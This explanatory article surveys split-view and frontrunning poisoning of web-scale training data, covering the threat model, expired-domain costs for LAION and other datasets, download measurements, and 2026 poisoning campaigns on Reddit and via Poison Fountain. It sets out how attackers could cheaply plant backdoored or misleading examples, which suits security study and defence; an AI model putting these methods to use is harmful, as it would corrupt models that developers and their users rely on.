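# Split-View and Frontrunning Poisoning of Machine-Learning Training Data

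## How training data is shared and where the two attacks enter

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds malicious examples to the training set, and a model trained on that set makes mistakes the attacker chose. For instance, it might mislabel one particular photograph but label all others correctly. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text.

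Split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning are two ways of getting malicious examples into very large datasets assembled from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named both attacks and measured how much data each could reach. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at a web address after the dataset's makers have looked at it and before other people download it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a malicious edit to a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy, so the copy keeps the edit even though moderators soon remove it from the site. Both names describe how malicious examples get into a dataset. Researchers had already studied for years what such examples do to a model that trains on them.

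### The question earlier research skipped

Large neural networks tolerate random errors in their training data fairly well, which is one reason developers came to accept billions of unchecked examples from the web. Deliberate errors do far more damage. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an attacker who controlled 0.001% of the training examples could cause a targeted mistake or plant a backdoor. Attackers targeting small, hand-checked datasets had to disguise malicious examples to get them past human annotators. With web-scale data, they can mostly skip the disguise because nobody looks at each item.

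Those experiments assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the dataset. To get them there, an outsider would have had to guess which pages a future crawl would collect. In the slides of a talk also called *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini contrasted some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with almost no real attacks, and promised an attack that works without a time machine. An outsider would seem to need one because they learn what a dataset contains when its makers publish it, after the contents have been collected. Whether the outsider can still tamper with the contents at that point depends on what exactly the makers publish.

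### Address lists and snapshots

LAION-5B is a dataset of five billion images with captions. The images take up several hundred terabytes, and few research groups can afford to store that much and serve it to everyone who asks. Anyone who distributed copies would also take on privacy and copyright questions, because the images include photographs of private people and copyrighted works. LAION-5B was therefore published as a list, with the web address of an image and a caption on each line. One line in the sample that Carlini shows pairs an image address with the words "a very typical bus station".

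A dataset in this form is called a distributed dataset. Its maintainer publishes the list, and its clients download the data to train models. Clients usually run a downloader, a program that saves whatever each address on the list returns. The most popular one is img2dataset. The client therefore relies on many strangers, since the addresses in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, are spread across 5.6 million domains.

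Other datasets contain the content itself. A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content from a particular time, and its curator is whoever takes and publishes the copies. (Carlini and colleagues call this a "centralized dataset".) Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both work this way. Because the underlying pages keep changing, curators take a fresh copy regularly, often every month. Using these copies saves clients effort and keeps large numbers of crawlers off the live site, which Wikipedia requires. Models trained on Wikipedia are therefore trained on its periodic copies, called dumps. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model, and BERT's makers recommend downloading the latest dump to reproduce their results.

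Address lists and snapshots both remove guesswork for an attacker. An address list names every page that clients will fetch, and a snapshot has a known source and, in Wikipedia's case, a published timetable.

### The threat model

Carlini and colleagues write a distributed dataset as a set of N pairs, {(url_i, c_i)}, where url_i is the i-th address and c_i is the accompanying caption or label. The maintainer collects item i at time t_i, and a client downloads it at a later time t_i'. The attacker changes the content at url_i at time t̂_i. For a snapshot dataset, t_i is when the curator copies item i, and every client afterwards receives the stored copy.

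The attacker in this threat model has little money, little skill and no inside information. Maintainers, curators and downloader developers are honest. The attacker can alter the content at a small subset of the addresses but cannot change the captions, and cannot add or remove addresses. Because the captions are fixed, an attacker who wants a model to associate a certain picture with a certain word has to find addresses whose captions already contain that word and then gain control of those addresses.

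The threat model also favors the defenders by excluding attackers who break into a website, pressure its owner, or tamper with unencrypted traffic on its way to the client. Carlini and colleagues leave out these methods on the grounds that they would only make poisoning easier.

The attacks depend on two assumptions. For distributed datasets, clients do not check that the content they receive matches what the maintainer saw. For snapshot datasets, curators and moderators need some time Δ, the detection time, to find and undo a malicious change. Both assumptions describe working practices that people can change, and the main defences are attempts to change them.

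In these symbols, split-view poisoning is a change that falls between collection and download:

t_i < t̂_i < t_i'

Frontrunning poisoning is a change that falls before the copy, by less than the time moderators need to catch it:

t_i − Δ ≤ t̂_i ≤ t_i

A single Δ is a simplification. Moderators take much longer to catch vandalism on an obscure article than on a busy one, which gives the attacker a wider window. If nobody ever notices a change, the attacker doesn't need to time it.

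### One image and one article

In a hypothetical example, a maintainer's crawler visits a small photography site on 1 March 2021 (time t_i) and records the address and caption of a picture of a bus station. The owner loses interest in the site, and its domain registration expires on 1 June.

*Domain-Z*, a 2016 study of lapsed domains by Lever, Walls and colleagues, lays out the usual steps by which a name ending in .com, .net or similar expires and becomes available again. The registrar, the company that manages the registration, must send the owner two warnings before expiry and one after. It then deletes the name, typically within 45 days of expiry. The old owner has another 30 days to pay to recover it, and five days after that anyone may register it. On this schedule, anyone can register the photography site's name by 20 August at the latest.

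In September, at t̂_i, an attacker registers the domain and places a different picture at the old address. A client who downloads the dataset in January 2022, at t_i', receives the attacker's picture with the maintainer's caption, while a client who downloaded it in April 2021 has the picture of the bus station. Both used the same list but hold different data, and neither has any reason to suspect it.

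For the encyclopedia article, the intervals are only minutes long. Suppose the curator's software copies the article at 14:00, and a moderator needs half an hour to notice and undo vandalism. If the attacker edits the article at 13:50, the snapshot captures the false text. The moderator restores the live page at 14:20, but the snapshot keeps the false text permanently. An edit at 13:15 would have been undone by 13:45, before the copy, and an edit at 14:05 would have missed this snapshot.

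The two attacks therefore require different things of the attacker. The buyer of the photography site needs lasting control but doesn't need to know when downloads will happen, because whoever holds the domain can wait, and every later download brings in the malicious picture. The vandal needs control for only a few minutes, which is free on Wikipedia, but has to know when the copy will be made. The attack on Wikipedia depends on how closely an outsider can predict that moment, which is an empirical question. Carlini and colleagues present frontrunning as an extension of split-view poisoning to sites where nobody can keep a malicious change in place.

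The two attacks also differ in whom they harm. Split-view poisoning affects only clients who download after t̂_i, so copies downloaded earlier may be clean. Frontrunning corrupts the published snapshot itself, so everyone who downloads it gets the same malicious text, and comparing a copy with the curator's would not reveal the poisoning.

### Where the names come from

The "views" in split-view poisoning are what the dataset's makers saw at the start and what later clients download. The term "split view" is also used in web security. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right site, and certificate transparency is a system of public logs that list these certificates so that outsiders can spot a fraudulent one. The system works only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest log operator can create a split view by showing one version to auditors and another to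 a victim. Carlini and colleagues mention certificate transparency as a model for publishing datasets more safely. In split-view poisoning, however, the dataset's maintainer gives everyone the same list in good faith, and an outsider changes the content it points to.

Front-running is an old term from securities trading. A broker who learns that a client is about to place a large order buys for himself first and profits when the order moves the price. The vandal in the previous example also gains by acting just before an event he knows is coming, but he needs only a public timetable and does not betray a confidence as the broker does. Carlini and colleagues use the verb loosely, writing in one passage that the attacker front-runs the collection procedure and in another that he front-runs the moderators.

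### Checking a name and using it later

Operating-system security has a much older version of the problem. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied programs in which a name comes to refer to a different object between one reference and the next. This is a kind of time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a property of an object and then acts as if the property still held, when it no longer does. Bishop and Dilger call the flaw a binding flaw when the program wrongly assumes that a name still refers to the same object.

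Their standard example is a Unix program that runs with full privileges and saves data for an ordinary user. The program first checks whether the user may write to the file /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X for writing. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, which the user had no right to alter. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

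Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions for an exploitable flaw: there must be an interval between check and use, and an untrusted person must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. An image dataset meets both conditions, and its interval can last years, whereas the Unix attacker had only an instant. Their analysis also relies on the difference between a file's path name, which the system looks up again every time, and a file descriptor, which stays attached to the object. A web address is like a path name. Carlini and colleagues make the same observation in a footnote for programmers, noting that clients treat the list as if it pointed to fixed content, when only the pointers are fixed.

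Frontrunning fits the pattern less well because the check comes last. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and reviews them afterwards, so a snapshot can include text that no moderator has seen. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) described a closer match in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, warning that even a temporary change to sensitive records could have far-reaching effects if somebody made a decision while the change was in place. Taking a scheduled snapshot is a decision of this kind.

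### Residual trust in lapsed domains

The closest precedent for split-view poisoning is the abuse of expired domains. Lever and colleagues introduced the term residual trust for the reputation a domain has built up, which passes automatically to whoever registers it next. One of their cases closely resembles the dataset attack. The site debian-multimedia.org was an unofficial source of software for Debian, a Linux operating system, and many users had added it to the list of sites their machines check for updates. Its operator moved to a new name, the old registration lapsed, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered it. The new owner could then offer software updates to machines that still had the old address on their lists. Debian's maintainers had to ask users to delete the entry by hand.

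Such takeovers were already common. Lever and colleagues found 27,758 domains that had appeared on public blacklists after expiring and changing owners. They counted 784 cases for 2009 to 2012 and more than 9,000 for 2014 alone.

*Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022) showed how little money an attacker needs. The researchers registered 201 lapsed domains for $1,464.64, a little over $7 each, and received about 650 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses in four months. No standard mechanism warns a visitor that a domain has a new owner. An encrypted connection does not help, because the new owner is at the other end of it.

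The traffic figures may not apply to every lapsed domain, because So and colleagues picked names that had been busy before they lapsed. In a small earlier trial, ten domains with little previous traffic drew no more visitors than machines with no domain name. A forgotten photography site would belong with those ten. But if a dataset lists the site's old picture, every client who runs a downloader over the list will request it, however few people ever visited the site.

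Re-registering lapsed domains has become routine. Infoblox (2026), a security company, counted around 65,000 previously owned domains re-registered per day in the first half of 2026. They made up nearly one in five new registrations under generic endings such as .com. The count is the vendor's own and covers registrations for every purpose, most of them unrelated to training data. A buyer interested in training data has an advantage over other buyers because the published list shows which lapsed domains host images, how many images each one hosts, and what the captions are.

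## Expired domains in public image datasets

Whoever registers a lapsed domain controls every address under it. If a dataset lists 5,000 pictures on a lapsed photography site, a buyer can gain control of all 5,000 addresses for a single registration fee.

How much of a dataset an attacker can poison by buying expired domains depends on how many of its domains have lapsed, how many images they host, and what registrars charge for them. Carlini and colleagues measured these factors for ten public datasets and added three newer ones when they revised their paper in 2024. Three of the original ten, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, contain photographs of faces labeled with the person's name, most often a celebrity's. The other seven pair images with captions that software extracted from web pages.

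### How the survey counted lapsed domains

Carlini and colleagues began by looking up every domain in each dataset in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. They did this from two data centres in different regions, once in May 2022 and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the reply for a name that has no record in the directory. A temporary fault is unlikely to produce that reply four times. They limited their queries to 500 per second. At that rate, they or an attacker could make one pass over the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M in a little over three hours.

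The gap between May and August also helps exclude names that failed lookups but could not yet be bought. A recently deleted name is in this state for 30 days, while its old owner can still recover it. A name in this state in May would have gone back to its owner or become available well before the August lookups.

Carlini and colleagues called a domain buyable if it was expired and at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. They added the second condition because an owner can keep paying for a domain without publishing a DNS record for it, so a missing record doesn't prove that the domain is for sale. They excluded names that registrars advertise but a squatter already holds, since buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

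These rules make the estimates cautious. To keep the survey unobtrusive, the researchers also asked for prices only for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, which for LAION-400M is fewer than one domain in 500. Lapsed domains outside the top 10,000 may be just as cheap, which is presumably why the published shares are all lower bounds. The survey also misses any domain that lapsed and found a new holder before May 2022, if the new holder gave it a working DNS record. The results therefore cover only domains that were still available and don't show how many had already changed hands.

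Carlini and colleagues used these prices to rank the available domains by images per dollar. Suppose one domain costs $12 and hosts 6,000 listed images, while another costs $40 and hosts 8,000. The first yields 500 images per dollar and the second 200, so the attacker starts with the first, even though it hosts fewer images, and continues down the ranking until the budget is spent.

### What $1,000 would buy

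The table below gives results for seven of the datasets. LAION-2B-en is the part of LAION-5B with English captions, CC-3M is the first Conceptual Captions dataset, and Falcon RefinedWeb is a web corpus built for the Falcon language models. The shares come from the revised paper by Carlini and colleagues. The last column is each buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset, so its figures are approximate.

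| Dataset | Size (millions) | Released | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 | 2023 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | 55,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
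| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

The text of the revised paper puts the share an attacker could buy at 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten original datasets, but the revised table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The range in the text matches the table in the first version, which Carlini and colleagues had calculated for a budget of $10,000. They apparently lowered the budget to $1,000 in the table without updating the text, so the revised table has the correct range for a $1,000 budget.

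For the ten original datasets, the share of images on expired domains is identical in both versions to the second decimal place. The revision has new prices but evidently no new domain lookups, so those shares still describe 2022.

For $1,000, an attacker can control at least 0.01% of the images in every dataset in the table, a rate that Carlini and colleagues cite as often sufficient in earlier poisoning experiments. LAION-2B-en only just reaches that rate, but 0.01% of so large a dataset is still more than 200,000 images. FaceScrub, which is small and old, has the largest buyable share, but that share is only about 600 photographs, at more than $1.50 each. In COYO-700M, which is large and fairly recent, the same $1,000 buys around 747,000 images, at about an eighth of a cent each.

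### The price of one image

Carlini and colleagues calculate that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for at most $60 a year. The dataset has 408 million images, so 0.01% is 40,800 images, which would cost at most about 0.15 cents each per year.

It is less clear how many of the other datasets the $60 figure applies to. The abstract mentions only LAION-400M and COYO-700M. The body of the paper extends the claim to every dataset, but the caption of the cost graph qualifies it with "often". LAION-2B-en is the doubtful case, because the share listed for a $1,000 budget is only "at least 0.01%".

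Control of 40,800 images can cost only $60 because some lapsed domains host unusually many of the listed images. LAION-400M averages about 73 images per domain. Lapsed domains cost So and colleagues a little over $7 each, so $60 would buy eight. Those eight would have to host about 5,000 images each, roughly 70 times the average, to supply all 40,800. A lapsed domain with only 73 images would cost about 10 cents an image.

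Once the best-stocked domains are gone, further images cost more. The figures for LAION-400M give a rough idea of how quickly:

- The first $60 buys about 40,800 images, at 0.15 cents each.
- The next $940 brings the total to about 204,000, at nearly 0.6 cents for each additional image.
- A further $9,000 brings it to about 245,000, using the 0.06% that Carlini and colleagues gave for $10,000 in their first version. Each additional image then costs around 20 cents.

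The last step is the least certain, because it depends on the difference between two rounded percentages and mixes prices from August 2022 and July 2023. The survey's limits may also explain part of the rise, since domains outside the top 10,000 had no price and so could not appear on the curve. Two other datasets show a similar pattern, though. Ten times the budget raised the buyable share from 0.10% to 0.15% in COYO-700M and from 0.61% to 0.79% in FaceScrub. The attack is cheap at small scale, but money alone doesn't buy control of a large part of a dataset. Even a buyer who obtained every expired domain in LAION-400M would hold 0.71% of its images.

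These prices assume that the attacker can use any image. An attacker who needs captions containing a particular word has to skip many of the domains with the lowest cost per image, and so pays more for each useful image. The attacker also has to renew the domains every year until the intended victim downloads the dataset, so a two-year wait doubles the cost from $60 to $120.

The calculation uses registrars' listed prices, but the researchers also bought some domains. For each dataset, they registered the three available domains that had hosted the most images and three others chosen at random. They served no images from these domains and used them only to count download requests. In the abstract of the talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini puts the share of each dataset that could be controlled by buying expired domains at 0.01%.

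### Why older lists are more exposed

A dataset's address list usually stays the same after publication while the domains on it keep expiring, so an attacker can buy more of them each year. In the three oldest datasets in the survey, the share of images on expired domains in 2022 was a little over half a percentage point for each year since release: 6.48% for PubFig (2010), 4.51% for FaceScrub (2014) and 3.70% for VGG Face (2015). In the three newest datasets, from 2023, Carlini and colleagues found between 0.09% and 0.24%.

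A dataset's age does not fully explain how many of its images are on expired domains. CC-3M was four years older than COYO-700M but had a smaller share on expired domains, 1.04% against 1.51%. The three oldest datasets are also the only three collections of faces, and domains that host celebrity photographs may expire at a different rate from those on the web as a whole, so the survey cannot separate the effect of age from that of subject matter.

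Expired domains are also much rarer than dead links. When Carlini and colleagues ran img2dataset on PubFig's list, 54.7% of the downloads failed outright and another 10.2% returned something that was not a valid image. For FaceScrub, the figures were 44.5% and 7.0%. Expired domains can account for only about a tenth of the failed downloads in either dataset, so someone who bought them could replace only a few per cent of the dataset's images. In many of the other cases, the website still exists but the image is gone, and only the site's owner or someone who breaks into the site can put a new image at the old address.

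### COYO-700M on its day of release

A weakness of the survey is that most of the datasets were a year or more old by August 2022, and many users had presumably downloaded them while the original owners still held the domains. Anyone who downloaded a dataset promptly would have been safe if exposure began only some time after release.

COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and they checked it for expired domains the same day. Domains hosting 0.1% of the images, or roughly 747,000 pictures, had already expired, and an attacker could have bought them all for less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that an attacker with $10,000 could have controlled 0.15% of the images.

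Some domains expire before a dataset is released because its list of addresses takes so long to compile. Collecting COYO took nearly a year, so the domains recorded first had almost that long to lapse before release. A maintainer could repeat all the lookups just before release and drop the lapsed domains, but others would start lapsing the next day.

COYO-700M's figure of 1.51% calls for some caution. The dataset was not public in May 2022, so it cannot have been included in that month's lookups. The figure presumably rests on a shorter test and may include names that were only temporarily out of service or still in their owners' recovery period. The buyable share is more reliable, because a name counted only if a registrar offered it for sale.

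### Evidence since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of buyable domains, so the figures above describe DNS records from 2022 (2023 for the three newest datasets) and prices from July 2023. If the lists have not changed, their exposure has probably grown, but any estimate of the increase would be a guess.

The closest later evidence concerns a different dataset, DataComp's CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions. It makes a good baseline because its makers kept only images they could fetch, so every address worked when they created the list in March 2023. Three groups have since tried to download parts of it:

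- In November 2024, researchers testing *LEMoN* (2024), a method for finding wrongly labelled images, could obtain 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in DataComp's smallest version. About 22% were missing.
- In April 2025, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), 21.4% of the addresses in a version of the same size failed, or 2.7 million.
- By 3 April 2026, the crawl described in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had tried 372 million addresses from a larger part of the list and fetched 76.1% of them.

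The three failure rates are close together, and the second is slightly lower than the first, although broken links generally do not start working again. Some of the failures must therefore come from the downloaders or from websites that block them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* partly confirms this, reporting that 19.0% of the errors were refusals of permission and that some of the refused images opened normally by hand. The study also attributes 1.5 million of the failures to websites that were no longer available, but that total overstates the failures caused by lapsed domains, because the site with the most missing images was still running and showed a login page.

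In the 2026 crawl reported in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, 10.9 million addresses, or 2.9% of those tried, failed because their host names did not resolve in DNS. Carlini's team looked for the same symptom, and the share in the 2026 crawl, which used a three-year-old list, is four times what they found for LAION-400M. But the 2026 test was much looser. A single failed lookup during a large crawl can also mean that the crawler's own DNS service was overloaded, and nobody checked whether a registrar would sell the names. The 2.9% suggests that a new survey would find many lapsed domains, but it cannot replace that survey.

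Address lists remain in use, though not all of the surveyed ones stayed public. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the LAION datasets as no longer public by June 2024 because they contained child sexual abuse material. A downloader run on a copy saved before a list was withdrawn will still request the same addresses.

Other datasets are still distributed only as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) explains that Incidents1M, a multi-label image collection, is released as a file of labels and web addresses because of copyright and bandwidth. The *Theia* researchers wanted exactly 100,000 usable images from it and knew that an unpredictable number of links would be dead, so they wrote a downloader that keeps trying addresses until it has 100,000 complete files. It discards partial downloads and error pages saved under an image's name. This check is designed to catch broken files,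 so an intact image from a domain's new owner would pass it.

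## Who downloads these datasets, and the search for real attacks

Buying lapsed domains helps an attacker only if people still download from the lists rather than reuse copies they already have. Carlini and colleagues checked how many did by counting requests to the six domains they had bought for each of the ten original datasets.

### Counting requests at lapsed domains

The researchers set up a simple server to answer for all the domains and started logging requests in August 2022. For each request, the server recorded the time, the full web address, any extra information the visitor's software sent, and a hash of the visitor's IP address. It answered every image request with "404 Not Found", which a downloader treats like any other dead link. The image addresses had already stopped working when the domains lapsed, so downloaders lost nothing. Each domain's home page explained the study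 and offered to return the domain to any owner who had let it expire by accident, but nobody got in touch.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, or roughly six a second. Some came from search engines and other visitors with no interest in training data, so the researchers needed a rule for recognising a real download. They counted an IP address as having downloaded a dataset if, within some period, its requests passed two tests:

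- **Recall:** it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the researchers' domains, including at least one from each of the six domains bought for that dataset.
- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that dataset.

Suppose the six domains together host 400 listed images. A client who requests 380 of these and makes 20 other requests scores 95% on both tests and counts as a download. A search engine's crawler that requests the same 380 images and 2,000 other pages has a precision of only 16%. Someone who follows an old link to a single picture fails the recall test.

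For CC-3M, Carlini and colleagues report the effect of each test on a month's traffic:

| Test applied | IP addresses per month | Image requests per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

The recall test removes nearly all the IP addresses but leaves more than half the requests. The 64 addresses that pass both tests made about 440 requests each, while the other 2,337 made about ten each.

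The order of the requests is further evidence that these were real downloads. A dataset's list is in random order, so a visitor who requests the images in exactly that order is almost certainly working through the list. Carlini and colleagues plotted the requests for Conceptual 12M, a larger successor to CC-3M, and identified several dozen users doing this. Some finished in a few hours, and others took weeks.

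Most of the traffic also probably came from one program, img2dataset. Software that requests a web page normally sends a user agent, a line of text that identifies the software. A single user agent accounted for 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains, and it matched the one in img2dataset's code. That user agent is for version 72 of the Firefox browser, which a newer version had replaced in February 2020. Few people would still have been browsing with version 72 in late 2022, so most of these requests are unlikely to have come from real Firefox users.

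### More than 800 downloads

Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads across all ten datasets that they could have poisoned. An attacker who bought domains from only one dataset would have reached far fewer clients. Even the least popular datasets had at least three downloads a month. Newer datasets were downloaded more often, but a smaller share of their images was hosted on domains that were for sale.

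The length of the study is uncertain. The first version of the paper, from February 2023, gives six months, which fits a server started the previous August. The revised version gives twelve months in its description of the method, but its results still report 800 downloads in six months. The server may have kept running after the researchers made their count. If the 800 downloads took twelve months, the average was about 67 a month, not about 133.

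The figures for CC-3M contain a second inconsistency. The revised table lists at least 29 downloads a month, but 64 IP addresses a month pass both tests described in the text. The table's figure is safer to use because it is lower and presented as a minimum.

The method probably misses many downloads. It assumes that each client uses a single IP address, but some users in the logs paused and resumed a few hours later from a different one. A client who splits a download among several machines may fail the recall test on each. Someone who downloads two datasets at once from the same IP address may fail the precision test for one of them.

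The CC-3M figures give a rough idea of how many downloads the count could be missing. Besides the 64 IP addresses that passed both tests, another 1,943 passed the precision test but failed the recall test. Together these 1,943 made about 15,000 requests a month, equivalent to 34 more complete downloads at 440 requests each. That is an upper estimate for these addresses, because some of the requests must have come from people or crawlers looking at a few pictures.

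The recall test also excludes clients who download only part of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that people downloaded the billion-image lists less often than smaller recent ones, which they attribute to the use of subsets. LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, for instance, take nearly all their images from LAION-2B-en. Anyone who downloads either one can receive a malicious image from a lapsed domain in the larger list, but the study would not count that download.

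A download does not always lead to a trained model. The logs don't record whether a client trained on the images or only tested a downloader, and a client who fetched the same dataset twice could count as two downloads. The study therefore shows that an attacker in 2022 would have had a steady supply of clients, but not how many models an attack would have affected.

### Looking for changed images and new owners

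Anyone could have carried out a split-view attack before 2022, because the lists were public and the lapsed domains were for sale. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since the dataset's release. Either change alone is common and usually innocent, since websites often resize or recompress their images and people buy lapsed domains for many reasons.

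The researchers could check for changed images with a cryptographic hash or a perceptual comparison. A cryptographic hash detects every change, including harmless recompression. A perceptual comparison measures whether two pictures look alike, so it ignores most harmless changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. To check whether a domain had a new owner, the researchers looked up its last purchase date in the public registration record.

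They began with CC-3M because they had the original image files. Among domains hosting more than ten of its images, the perceptual comparison found only one that met both conditions. It belonged to a domain squatter, someone who buys domain names hoping to resell them or earn money from visitors, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. The cryptographic comparison found the same domain and two others, but those two were false alarms. Their DNS records had temporarily lapsed and their images had been recompressed, but their owners hadn't changed.

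The squatter presumably wanted advertising money, but the effect on the dataset was the same as in a split-view attack. Anyone who downloaded CC-3M after the purchase received the original captions paired with an advertisement instead of the original pictures. An attacker could have poisoned the dataset in the same way by serving a different image.

LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, only their CLIP embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that the CLIP model computes from an image, and similar images get similar lists. The researchers compared the embeddings from the November 2021 release with embeddings of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the similarity score was below 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

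By that measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, or about 45% of the dataset. Around three quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that appeared malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners or were for sale, and others had hidden ownership details.

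### What the search could have missed

The LAION-400M result can rule out a widespread attack but not a small one. If 3,000 of the domains the researchers examined were a random sample and all were clean, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the domains with changed images were malicious. Among 4.2 million domains, that could still mean nearly 4,200 malicious ones, and the cheapest attack on LAION-400M would have needed only about eight. Checking the 700 domains with the most changed images improves the odds of finding an attacker who bought domains with many images, but would not help if the attacker's domains ranked below those 700.

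The two conditions would also have missed some attacks. An attacker who broke into a website, or an owner who deliberately changed the images, would not have changed the registration record. An attacker could also have restored the original images or abandoned the domain before April 2022. Hidden ownership details make a sale harder to confirm. The CC-3M search left out domains with ten images or fewer. Carlini and colleagues report searching only two datasets, so the other eight could have contained undetected attacks.

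The last LAION-400M download dates from August 2022, about six months before the paper made the method public, so the search cannot show whether anyone has used the method since then.

The search also covered only split-view poisoning. A search for past frontrunning would need different evidence, such as edits that moderators soon undid but that survive in a snapshot. Vandals sometimes make such edits just before a snapshot by chance, so a single example would not prove that anyone had timed the edit deliberately.

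### Confirmed attacks since the paper

In the May 2024 revision of their paper, Carlini and colleagues still wrote that they knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset. The press reported deliberate poisoning campaigns in 2026, but the reports describe other methods, and none mentions buying a lapsed domain to change a listed image or timing an edit to a snapshot.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A developer who never comes across a backdoor's trigger may have no reason to inspect the training data, and even one who did find a malicious picture might have trouble showing how it got there.

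### False posts on Reddit

The best-documented campaign of 2026 took place on r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum created in January. Its members post absurd claims as if they were true, hoping AI systems will repeat them. The forum's anonymous moderator said they started it purely out of hatred for generative AI, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026). Press counts of its membership that summer ranged from 34,000 to 46,000.

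In June, members posted that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting President Trump, who also died. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, presented the story as fact. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* reports that the answer appeared to be supported by WKNA News, a website that imitates a local newsroom and had copied jokes from the forum. Search Assist also cited a genuine ABC News report about a rabies case in Ohio, but that report mentioned neither man. The Brave browser's AI assistant repeated the story too.

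DuckDuckGo acknowledged the error and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", according to The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*. The company said it had resolved the problem and would change how the tool handles such cases. Brave told users to check the sources, saying that search engines and AI systems can temporarily reflect fabricated articles, Gândul reports. Reddit took no action against the forum. A spokesperson said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that the forum's content was clearly satire and so would not generally count as misleading under Reddit's policy.

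None of this shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist cited by Exame, points out that Search Assist had retrieved false pages from the web and summarised them without properly judging their reliability. The model behind it could have been working correctly. The dates fit his account. The posts gave 5 and 7 June as the dates of death, and screenshots of the false answers were circulating by 27 June. A search tool can use a new page as soon as it is indexed, whereas a model learns from new text only when its developer trains it again.

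The same posts could still end up in training data. Exame reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year to train its models on the site's conversations. Other researchers have measured how often planted comments survive collection and filtering. Even if these posts survived, the method would be neither split-view poisoning nor frontrunning. Members publish the false text openly and leave it up, so nobody has to change a listed page later or guess when a copy will be made.

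### Poison Fountain

Another campaign, Poison Fountain, directly targets training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project launched in January 2026, stating on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. People are unlikely to notice the links, but a crawler that follows them receives a long stream of code containing logic errors and other bugs. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

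Poison Fountain aims to damage models generally, while the attacker that Carlini and colleagues describe wants a model to make a particular mistake. General damage is probably harder to achieve, because developers screen for low-quality data and a model can tolerate a fair amount of it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter and review their data before training. Landymore leaves open how many websites will adopt the links and how easily companies can remove the faulty code.

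### Pages served only to crawlers

Some websites go further than hiding links and send AI crawlers different pages from the ones people see. Here the content depends on who is asking, while in split-view poisoning it depends on when they ask. If x(u, t, v) stands for what web address u returns at time t to visitor v, the difference is:

- **Split-view poisoning:** x(u, t_i, v) ≠ x(u, t_i', v). The same visitor gets different content before and after the attacker's change.
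- **Crawler-only pages:** x(u, t, person) ≠ x(u, t, crawler). Two visitors get different content at the same moment.

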